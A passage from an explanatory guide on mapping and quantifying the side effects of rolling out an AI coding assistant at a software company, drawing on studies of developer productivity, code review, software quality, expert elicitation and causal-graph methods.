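- **Excluded:** repair work, junior developers' skills, licence fees and blame for defects.

Each exclusion needs a reason. The company's first sketch had an arrow from faults back to new code, because repairs took developers away from new work. The group checked and found that a separate team did nearly all the repairs, so it removed the arrow. The company also left out junior developers' skills, which may well suffer but probably over several years, and licence fees, which are already in the budget. It left out the blame that Lehner and Yeo describe because it doesn't record who approved a defective change, and so expects little of that blame for now. If any of these reasons stops being true, the company will know which part of the graph to redraw.

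Sterman advises being especially suspicious of anything a model takes as given. He cites Cisco, which blamed a $2.2 billion inventory write-off and mass layoffs in 2001 on the wider economy. Later research found that Cisco's own supply chain, production planning, prices and credit terms had helped create the bubble in demand and its collapse. The company planning the AI rollout should ask whether each item on its second list would stay the same if the rollout went ahead. The number of reviewers would stay the same only if managers didn't hire more when the queue grew.

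### A larger model, of pausing AI

Boundaries are harder to set when the subject has no obvious edges. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes an attempt to model how regulation might limit the development of AI. The team did this work at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams carry out AI safety projects.

The team began by building directly in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool, but kept making detailed subsystems that wouldn't connect to one another. They made progress once they wrote "causal stories", plain-English accounts of single feedback loops. In one of these, faster AI development makes the economy depend on AI, the companies that profit lobby against a pause, and development continues. Part of the team searched the research literature for evidence for and against each story, while the others drew the most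 important stories as informal maps and looked for connections. They turned the map into stocks, flows and equations only after it made sense. If a step was hard to specify, they took that as a gap in their understanding and went back to the research.

To keep the model from growing indefinitely, the team added a node only if it helped complete a feedback loop in an important causal story. The story had to be about rules that limit AI capabilities and be supported by research. They would expand a node into a more detailed submodel only if it mattered to the whole system, its current output didn't match known patterns, and fixing the mismatch required more inputs.

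This rule works well for studying how a system behaves over time, but badly for finding side effects. In the software company's graph, nothing leads out of customer losses, so that node isn't part of any loop and the rule would exclude it. Many harms matter to the people who suffer them but never feed back to whoever caused them. A deployer should include a node if it is an outcome that someone cares about or if it lies on a path to one.

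The team put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The scale simplified the mathematics but made sudden events awkward to represent. Public anger often follows a single shocking incident, but the model replaces these incidents with a smooth "incident rate". It could therefore miss a case in which nothing happens for years and then a government acts within a week.

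Critics of system dynamics have long objected that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that when they had to make an assumption precise enough to calculate with, they noticed how doubtful it was, and their list of known unknowns grew. That seems a fair description of how building a model helps its builders, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the finished line graph, which looks equally precise whether the builders were confident or guessing.

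The team also used their own sense of what was plausible to correct the model, so its results can't count as independent support for their views. They recognise this and treat the output mainly as a check on consistency. More seriously, they did not systematically vary the numbers to see whether the results held (a sensitivity analysis). They call this the natural next step and say they lacked the time and tools. They still suggest that transparency and a fast response to incidents are among the governance variables with the most leverage in the model, but without a sensitivity analysis, nobody can tell how far that depends on the numbers they chose.

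One of their results does not depend on such choices. In a separate small model, some capacity keeps growing, and a limiter responds to the gap between the two. The simplest equations that give their result are:

growth of capacity = a × gap

growth of limiter = b × gap

The gap then changes at a rate of (a − b) × gap. If b is larger than a, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If a and b are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if a is larger, capacity grows exponentially. The starting values affect only how high the curve goes and how soon. Regulation that always responds too weakly to the gap can therefore delay the growth but never stop it, whatever the units.

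### Drafting a graph with a language model

A company with years of incident reports and meeting notes might have a language model draft the graph. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) do this for fuzzy cognitive maps in three steps, each with its own instructions. The model first lists every noun and noun phrase in a text and replaces pronouns with whatever they refer to. It then keeps as nodes only the nouns that describe something that can increase or decrease and that have causal connections to others. Finally, it looks for verbs connecting each pair of nodes and gives each link a sign and a weight. It has to quote the text as evidence for each link.

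The quotations make mistakes easier to catch. In one example, the model links "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" and quotes a sentence about how missing citations make it hard to tell truth from misinformation. Panda and colleagues describe this link as negative, but the sentence supports a positive one, because difficulty rises as citations become scarcer. They also warn that language models often confuse positive and negative links unless given such detailed instructions.

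Panda and colleagues compared the method with a human on a single paragraph from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, produced 5 nodes and 6 links, and the human produced 4 nodes and 5 links. When they ran both maps forward, the nodes that the maps shared settled into the same two-step cycle. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because only one person read one paragraph and maps this small can behave in only a few ways. The test also compared two readings of an opinion piece, so it can't show whether either map describes the world correctly.

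*Causal Cartographer* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2025) worked on a much larger scale. Its system read about 500 news events from 2020 connected with oil prices and built a graph of 975 nodes and 1,337 links. It stored a supporting passage with each node and checked new nodes against existing ones to avoid duplicates. Before drawing any links, the language model also had to name causes that the article did not mention but that directly affected something in it. This step is valuable because common causes often go unmentioned. But no passage can support these added causes, so a person has to check them with special care.

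The resulting graph contained few feedback loops. News articles usually explain an event by what came before it, so a model that extracts the stated causes will probably find mostly chains, much as Axelrod's researchers did with political leaders. The software company's documents are also limited to how the company worked before the rollout. A language model could use old incident reports to find the link from the review queue to defects, but people would still have to ask about loops and supply the links that start from the rollout.

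### Merging several maps

Several people, or several language models, will draw different maps of the same situation. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, describe the usual way to combine fuzzy cognitive maps, which is to weight them and add them up. For each possible link, the calculation is:

merged weight = v₁ × (weight in map 1) + v₂ × (weight in map 2) + …

The weights v determine how much each map counts, and they add up to 1. If a map lacks a node, all links to and from that node count as zero in that map.

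Panda and colleagues merged a 15-node map by Gemini with a 20-node map by ChatGPT, giving the two equal weight. The merged map had 24 nodes and 52 links. Both models had been given the full Kissinger article and the same instructions, yet their maps shared only 11 nodes. A company that used just one of the models would have missed several nodes that the other included.

Merging can also reveal loops. Suppose the reviewer draws an arrow from code changes to the queue, and the developer draws one from the queue to code changes. Neither map has a loop on its own, but the merged map does. Fuzzy cognitive maps allow loops, but Bayesian networks don't, so merging two Bayesian networks this way could produce an invalid graph.

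Averaging treats a link that someone left out as a judgement that there is no effect. Suppose the five people at the company's workshop had each drawn a map beforehand, and only the developer had included the link from the queue to further changes, with a weight of −0.5. The merged weight would be −0.1. The link would nearly disappear because four people hadn't thought of it, even though the company is looking for links that people tend to miss. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one person gives a link +0.6 and another gives it −0.6, the result is zero, the same as if both thought it had no effect.

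*Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) proposes weighting experts' maps according to the question. It borrows the legal idea that evidence is relevant only if it bears on the dispute and could change someone's mind. An expert's map gets more weight the more its predictions differ from those of the combined map. This gives a lone dissenter more influence, even if the dissenter is wrong.

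Their test can't show which happens more often. They made seven artificial experts by randomly altering one 13-node map of stroke risk, and treated them all as equally credible. One expert began with half of the total weight and ended with between 8% and 13% for the four starting points they report. This was probably because the combined map was so similar to that expert's map that the expert seemed to add little.

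With eight links, the company can compare the five maps without a formula and ask whoever drew an unusual arrow to explain it. If the other four find the explanation convincing, the arrow goes into the graph at full strength. Averaging makes more sense for maps with hundreds of links, where nobody has time to discuss each one. Even then, the company should record how many people drew each link and whether they agreed on its sign.

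## Estimating how strong each link is

The eight links in the software company's graph still need strengths. A link's strength is how much the second node changes when the first changes by a given amount, while the second node's other causes stay the same. It needs units and a time span. For example, "a 10% longer review queue increases defects by 2% within a month" is usable and can be tested against later records.

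Studies of coding assistants usually measure what happened after developers adopted an assistant and everyone around them adjusted, and seldom isolate a single link. At the software company, a figure from such a study would already include the slowdown caused by a long review queue. If the company used that figure as the strength of the arrow from the rollout to code changes and then calculated the loop as well, it would count the slowdown twice.

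### Five sources, from trial to guess

| Source | How it works | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the assistant | The tasks, people or time span may not resemble the company's |
| Natural experiment | An outside event decides who gets it, or when | The event may have changed something else too |
| Adjusted survey estimate | Analysts compare heavy users with similar light users | The survey may not have asked about a common cause, and answers record impressions |
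| Structured expert judgement | Several people estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again | They may all share a mistaken belief |
| Guess | One person writes down a number | Anything |

This ranking is a default, and a weak trial can be worse evidence than good records. A two-hour exercise with volunteers provides little evidence about a year of work on old code. In a trial inside the company, the extra code from developers with the assistant joins the same review queue as everyone else's, so the assistant can also affect the comparison group.

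The great advantage of a trial is that random assignment spreads energetic developers evenly across both groups. Without it, they tend to adopt new tools first. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where early adopters were submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than other developers even before they had the tools. Energy is a common cause of adoption and output here, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would wrongly attribute this existing gap to the assistant.

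A true natural experiment would be a seller that activates licences office by office, in an order unrelated to anyone's work. More often, developers choose when to start. Analysts can then use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters' output after − before) − (others' output after − before)

Suppose adopters go from 30 code changes a month to 36 while their colleagues go from 15 to 16. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives an effect of 20 changes, but difference-in-differences subtracts the colleagues' increase from the adopters' and gives 5. The method removes lasting differences between people and changes that affect everyone. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which fails if developers adopt the assistant just as they start a busy project. Because of this assumption, it provides weaker evidence than a natural experiment,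 though usually stronger evidence than a survey.

Differences between the people in a dataset can also be hidden common causes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at pull requests, which are code changes proposed for review, in public AI projects on GitHub. Those with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the calculation weighted contributors. One explanation is that a few prolific people use AI heavily and get little review anyway. A company that treated the raw gap as an effect of AI-written code would be assigning a strength to a link that may not exist.

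### How much more code developers submit

The trials differ even on whether AI speeds developers up. He and colleagues cite randomised trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and one by the research organisation METR in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. The developers in METR's trial still believed that AI had made them 20% more efficient, according to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The software company's only evidence for its first link is developers' impressions, so it could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. But METR tested tools from early 2025, and the assistants have changed a great deal since.

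He and colleagues followed one company over a much longer period. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (To merge a pull request is to accept it into the shared code.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. How much of that increase the tools caused depends on the comparison:

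| Comparison | Pull requests relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer against their own past, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
| The same, after removing changes that all developers shared each month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect since adoption, using only colleagues who had not yet adopted as the comparison (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

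The first figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. They think the last two figures are too low, because those methods attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the time period, when much of it may have come from growing use of AI. That is plausible, but neither of those two figures is statistically significantly different from zero, and nobody can show how much of the surge came from the tools.

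The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in codebases begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. He and colleagues describe their case as closer to an upper bound than an average, because this company paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. For a software company with mostly old code, the lower half of the range is a better starting point.

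The length of the study also matters. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising for months. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode, describes a May 2026 DORA report in which productivity dips for one to three months before climbing. He and colleagues found no dip in the number of pull requests. Under either pattern, a six-week pilot would be a poor guide to the second year.

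### How the effect shrinks along the chain

More code is worth little to the company unless it becomes features that customers use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages between the two for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Comparing them with apparent non-users from the same year would have been unreliable, because some of those developers were probably using AI privately.

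They also checked whether people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who took out a paid GitHub subscription without AI features were briefly more active but had no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is a rough ceiling for the bias from this timing, compared with a 109% gain from interactive AI agents.

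The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
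| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's best-known figures are increases of 180% in commits and 30% in releases for all generations of tools together, including agents that work unattended. These figures are close to the sums of separate estimates from people who adopted different tools in different years, so no single group went through the whole change. The estimate for releases is also less certain than the others. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were about 1% and 0%.

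Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to weak links. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work such as reviewing and testing, which limits the result if it doesn't speed up too. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a stage needs them in fixed proportions, and at any value below one, even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount.

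For interactive agents, 65% more pull requests came with 20% more releases, or about 3% more releases for every 10% more pull requests. The software company could use this ratio as the strength of its link from code changes to features released, but it may be too low because one release can contain many features. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests for features grew faster than pull requests overall, which suggests a much stronger link. But they identified features partly from pull request titles, which AI tools often write, and a merged feature isn't necessarily one that customers want. The company should try both a low and a high value.

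The chain is weakest at the customers' end. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before mid-2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found no matching rise in use during the apps' first three months, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to find them. An existing customer waiting for a promised feature differs from a stranger browsing an app store, so this evidence doesn't set the company's link from features to customer losses at zero, but it does make the sales case for that link look optimistic.

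### What happens to review and quality

In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers absorbed much of the extra work. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

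After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both findings could be right, since teams differ in when they ask for another revision. The company can measure this link itself from its queue records.

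AI's effect on software quality is harder to estimate. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about throughput (the speed at which changes reach users) and instability (releases that need immediate repair and unplanned releases to fix problems). Its 2024 survey linked every 25% rise in AI adoption to 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

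The 2025 report compares two people "who share the same traits, environment, and processes" but differ in AI adoption. A survey can only approximate this comparison. A firm rushing to beat a competitor might push its staff to use AI and also release software before it's ready, and deadline pressure would then inflate the association between AI and instability. DORA's measure of adoption also includes how much people trust AI's output, and good automated tests may lead teams both to trust it more and to release faster. The estimates are small in any case, at no more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

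He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, and no meaningful fall in the share that developers merged. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports much worse results from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. In its data on about 22,000 developers, the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled over two years. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, attributes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's May 2026 report. That is also more than a tripling, so the two figures may come from the same data and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

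The sources disagree partly because they count different things. Teams often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so an incident doesn't always lead to a revert. The Faros figures also compare two periods, and much else could have changed between them. He and colleagues report no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out some harm to it. People were reading much less by the end, so a small rise in serious faults seems more likely than none, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that the company's defect rate tripled.

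The number of faults can also rise when the share of faulty changes doesn't. At that company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The software company's node counts defects per month, but its graph has no direct arrow from code changes to defects because the workshop considered only hurried reviewers. The company now adds that arrow with a plus sign. If it merges 20% more changes and the same share are faulty, customers will encounter about 20% more defects even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

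DORA's 2025 survey found no measurable relationship between AI adoption and either burnout or friction (whatever gets in the way of people's work). DORA suggests that some managers respond to faster tools by expecting more output, which leaves people as stretched as before. A 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes software for teams, had a similar result for friction. Of the 1,155 developers surveyed, 28% reported clearly less friction than before AI and 50% reported about the same, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*. Both surveys average over many kinds of work, so a reviewer whose load has just doubled could be much worse off without changing either result.

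Survey results can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers the same survey, in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools are unlikely to have become worse. People may have stopped comparing their work with how it was before AI, or the sample may have changed as almost everyone adopted the tools. A company that had based a link's strength on the first figure would have had to reduce it drastically a year later.

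### Asking experts

No published study covers the link from features to customer losses at this company, and the company has no records of it, so it has to ask people for estimates. The way it asks affects the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for collecting such estimates from SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, and tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

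They first choose specific scenarios, defined by who attacks whom and how. They then break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds combines the chances of its separate steps. The third stage is to set a baseline by estimating every quantity for attackers who use little or no AI. The next stage is to pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a test, and ask experts how each quantity would change for a model with a given score. Finally, a computer combines the answers.

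To question experts, they use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Suppose the software company loses 200 customers a year. It asks the five people from its workshop how many it would lose in a year if it released 10% more features and nothing else changed.

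In the first stage, investigate, each person looks at the evidence and answers alone. They give the lowest plausible number, the highest, their best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in between. Asking for the extremes first makes people less likely to fix on one number and put a narrow range around it. The manager answers 150, 190 and 170, and is 60% sure. The organiser converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence, say 80%, by stretching it:

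new lower limit = 170 − (170 − 150) × 80/60 ≈ 143

new upper limit = 170 + (190 − 170) × 80/60 ≈ 197

In the second stage, everyone sees all the answers without names and discusses the differences. The support worker's best guess is 198, because most of the customers she talks to leave over price or after a serious fault. The group learns that the manager was thinking of sales lost to people who had never been customers. The discussion is meant to catch misunderstandings like this one and to share evidence, and the group doesn't have to agree.

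In the third stage, each person gives a new estimate in private, so nobody has to defend an earlier answer in front of a boss. The organiser then combines the estimates, usually by taking a plain average. If the best guesses in this second round are 188, 190, 195, 196 and 196, the average is 193, or 3.5% fewer losses for 10% more features. As with merged maps, the company should also keep the individual answers, since the average hides disagreement.

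Murray and colleagues also ask for a range around each best guess. They turn the ranges into probability distributions and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every quantity and calculates the result. This produces estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". These are easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly", and people who disagree can identify which quantity they disagree about.

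Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Ten answers from one model are not independent, because they all draw on the same training. The five employees have all heard the same sales presentation, so their estimates are not fully independent either, though the problem is milder.

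Experts make better estimates about things whose results they see. The reviewer sees how long her queue is every morning, but she rarely learns which of the changes she approved later failed. So her estimate of how much a longer queue slows developers down deserves more weight than her estimate of how many faults it lets through.

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. An outcome graph contains many small cascades, and multiplying quantities along a straight chain can't represent feedback, such as a queue that slows down the developers who fill it. The company can still use the IDEA protocol for individual links, because each question is about only two nodes.

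### When the action changes the link

Even an accurate estimate of a link's strength can become wrong once the company acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the models that governments used to compare policies. The models relied on relationships in past data, such as unemployment tending to be lower when inflation was higher. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on how people chose to behave under the old policy. If a government deliberately kept inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the lower unemployment could disappear.

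The software company has the same problem with its link from code changes to the review queue. Its evidence comes from busy months before the rollout, when reviewers knew the rush would end. They stayed late and read nearly everything, and the queue grew. After the rollout every month is busy, and reviewers won't keep staying late for a year. They might instead approve small changes without reading them, or managers might buy an automated reviewer.

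Both more or less happened at the company that He et al. studied, which kept up with a surge in pull requests by letting work bypass human reviewers. A forecast based on its earlier busy months would probably have overestimated the queue and missed the drop in human review. The same kind of forecast for the software company would attribute defects to the wrong cause and might lead the company to hire reviewers for code that no longer reaches them.

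Targets can change behaviour as well. In Atlassian's survey, 60% of developers said their organisation treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% admitted they sometimes use AI more than they need to because they feel it is expected. He and colleagues cite the related Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company counts pull requests and rewards people for them, the count could stop measuring what it used to (Goodhart's law), and relationships estimated before the reward could stop holding (the Lucas critique).

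New tools create a similar difficulty even if people don't change their habits. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model of the production chain to autocomplete and used it to predict the results for interactive agents. The model underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds, because agents also help with later stages that autocomplete doesn't.

Lucas's critique applies more strongly to links that depend on people's choices. A reviewer who reads every line will need more time for a longer change under almost any policy, but whether she reads every line is a choice. The company can therefore mark each link that depends on a choice and ask the people who make it what they would do if the new conditions lasted. For example, it can ask reviewers what they would do if their queue stayed twice as long all year, rather than what they did in the last busy month.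 For these links, evidence from companies that have already used an assistant for a year is usually more useful than the company's own records from before the rollout, even though the other companies' developers and code are different.

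## Calculating the effect on outcomes nobody aimed at

The software company now has a graph and at least a guess at the strength of most links. It wants to know how the rollout will affect defects and customer losses, which it did not buy the assistant to change. The signs of the links can answer part of this question, and they are worth trying first because they need no numbers.

### Tracing signs

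The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its links. Three paths run from the rollout to customer losses:

| Path | Signs of the links | Sign of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout → code changes → review queue → defects → customer losses | + + + + | + |
| Rollout → code changes → features released → customer losses | + + − | − |
| Rollout → defects → customer losses | − + | − |

The paths to losses have opposite signs, so the signs don't show whether losses will rise or fall overall. The same is true of defects. Features will increase, because the only path to them is positive and the loop from the queue back to code changes can weaken the increase but not reverse it.

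*Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013) turns this into rules a computer can apply to a Bayesian network with signs instead of probability tables. Two parallel paths combine to give their shared sign, or a question mark if their signs are opposite. A question mark spreads to everything downstream, so customer losses would stay undetermined even if features had no effect on them, because defects are undetermined.

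The multiplication rule comes from ordinary probability. Suppose the rollout makes a long queue 30 percentage points more likely, and a long queue makes a bad month for defects 20 points more likely. Along that path, the rollout makes a bad month 6 points more likely (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). If one of the two differences were negative, the product would also be negative. Neither difference can be larger than 1, so the effect can only shrink as a chain of this kind gets longer.

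Signs can also rule out bad plans when they can't identify the best one. In Wellman's example, a doctor can treat a patient for a disease the patient may not have. The treatment may cure the disease but can have unpleasant side effects, and testing first carries its own risk. The signs rule out all but three of the eight possible strategies: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Testing and then treating everyone, for example, adds the risk of the test without changing who gets treated. By the same reasoning, the software company shouldn't pay for a pilot if its managers would go ahead whatever the result, unless the pilot is useful for something else.

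In some graphs, the signs of the links are enough to determine whether each effect is positive or negative. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) shows that this is true of a stable system if its nodes can be sorted into two groups, with only positive links inside each group and only negative links between them. The company's graph doesn't meet this condition. Code changes and the queue would have to be in the same group because the link from code changes to the queue is positive, but the link back is negative, so they would also have to be in different groups. Any dampening loop causes the same conflict, and most organisations have at least one.

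Roughly ranking links by strength sometimes shows which of two opposing effects is larger. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) gives the example of antibiotics, which reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid but increase it by disturbing the gut's bacteria. In the paper's example, a link is strong if it changes a probability by at least 0.30, and weak if it changes it by less. Both links on the typhoid path are strong, so its effect is at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both links on the other path are weak, so its effect is at most 0.09, and antibiotics reduce diarrhoea overall.

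This only works neatly for paths of the same length. Two strong links in a row could have a combined effect as small as 0.09, while a single weak link could have an effect of almost 0.30. The company has to compare a path of three links through the queue with one slight link from the rollout to defects, so labeling links "strong" or "weak" wouldn't answer its question.

### Why larger graphs give fewer clear answers

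The number of paths grows much faster than the number of nodes. If every node had an arrow to every other, a graph of six nodes would have 65 paths from the action to any one outcome, and a graph of ten nodes would have 109,601. Real graphs have far fewer arrows, but each new arrow can still create many paths. A single path with the opposite sign makes the total undetermined.

Ecologists have studied this problem most closely, because they often know which species eats which but not how much. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, tried to measure how undetermined a prediction is. They count the routes by which a change in one species can affect another, including the loops along the way, and calculate:

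weight = (difference between the numbers of positive and negative routes) / (total number of routes)

A weight of 1 means that all routes have an effect in the same direction, and a weight of 0 means that they are evenly split. In a five-node graph of a plankton community, 8 of the 25 predictions had a weight of 1 and 5 had a weight of 0. Dambacher and colleagues then took 18 graphs with five or ten nodes, gave each one thousands of random sets of strengths, and checked how often the majority of routes predicted the right direction. A weight of 0.5 means there are three routes in one direction for each route in the other. Above that weight, the prediction was generally right more than 90% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly below it.

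Without its loop, the company's graph has one positive and two negative paths to customer losses, which gives a weight of 1/3. Defects have one positive and one negative path, which gives a weight of 0. These weights are too low to rely on the sign of either effect.

Predictions for large food webs are much less reliable. In 1988 the ecologist Yodzis studied a food web in Narragansett Bay and found that its responses depended heavily on the exact strengths of the links. Dambacher and colleagues later reanalyzed that web and found that every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10, so the signs alone could not have predicted much. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) estimated that this becomes a serious obstacle at only about 25 links between pairs of species. A systems map from a few workshops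 can easily have several times as many.

But Novak and colleagues also found that even poor estimates of the strengths give better predictions on average than signs alone. So the company has good reason to use its guesses, as long as it also checks how much they affect the predictions.

Complexity doesn't always make outcomes harder to predict, though. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, simulated food webs in which the species' body sizes determined the strengths of the links between them. Webs with a higher share of the possible links present were more predictable, because most links were weak and a few strong ones determined the outcome. Larger webs were still harder to predict than smaller ones, but by less than earlier work suggested. A company has no equivalent of body size to set the strengths of the links in its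 causal graph, so it can't assume that its graph behaves this way. It can still look for a few dominant links before it spends time on the weak ones.

### Multiplying and adding strengths

The simplest way to include effect sizes is to assume that effects are linear, meaning that doubling a cause doubles its effect. The effect along a path is then the product of the strengths of its links, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths.

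All the strengths below are invented. One unit means 10% of a node's level before the rollout, so a strength of 0.6 from code changes to the queue means 10% more code changes make the queue 6% longer.

| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rollout | Code changes | 1.0 |
| Code changes | Review queue | 0.6 |
| Review queue | Defects | 0.5 |
| Assistant rollout | Defects | −0.1 |
| Defects | Customer losses | 0.4 |
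| Code changes | Features released | 0.3 |
| Features released | Customer losses | −0.5 |

The last figure is hopeful, matching the second most optimistic of the five colleagues' estimates, which averaged −0.35. The first calculation leaves out the loop. It also leaves out the direct arrow from code changes to defects that the company added after looking at the evidence on quality, because the company has no figure for it yet.

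For defects, the path through the queue gives 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the direct link gives −0.10. Defects rise by 0.20, or 2%. For customer losses, the calculation is:

through the queue: 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.12

through features: 1.0 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15

through the assistant's warnings: −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04

total: 0.12 − 0.15 − 0.04 = −0.07

Customer losses fall by 0.7%, even though customers encounter more defects. A manager who looked only at the total might conclude that the rollout hardly affects customers, when it causes some to leave and slightly more to stay. These are probably different customers, so those who leave because of defects don't benefit from the features that keep the others.

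The calculation also replaces the question mark for defects with a condition that people can debate. Defects rise if the product of the three strengths along the path through the queue is larger than 0.1, the reduction from the assistant's warnings. In a small graph, such a condition is often more useful than the total because it shows what would have to be true for the answer to change. Dambacher and colleagues point out that in a large graph the condition may contain hundreds of terms, too many for anyone to interpret.

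### Adding the loop

Give the link from the queue back to code changes a strength of −0.5. Code changes now depend on the queue and the queue depends on code changes, so the company has to solve for both together:

code changes = 1.0 − 0.5 × queue

queue = 0.6 × code changes

Substituting the second line into the first gives code changes = 1 − 0.3 × code changes, so code changes = 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The remaining nodes follow from that figure:

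| Node | Change without the loop | Change with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Review queue | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Features released | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Defects | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Customer losses | −0.07 | −0.063 |

The loop removes almost a quarter of the extra code the company paid for and about a third of the extra defects. Customer losses barely change, because the loop weakens the harmful path through the queue and the helpful path through features in the same proportion.

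One can get the same answer by following the change around the loop. The first round adds 1 unit of code changes. The longer queue then takes away 0.3, which shortens the queue and brings back 0.09, and so on:

1 − 0.3 + 0.09 − 0.027 + … = 1/1.3

For a graph with many loops, it is easier to let a computer do this with matrices. Put the strength of the link from node j to node i in row i and column j of a table B. Let a be a list with 1 for the rollout and 0 for every other node, and let x be the list of total changes. Each node's change is what the action does to it directly plus what arrives along its links, so:

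x = a + Bx

x = (I − B)⁻¹a = a + Ba + B²a + B³a + …

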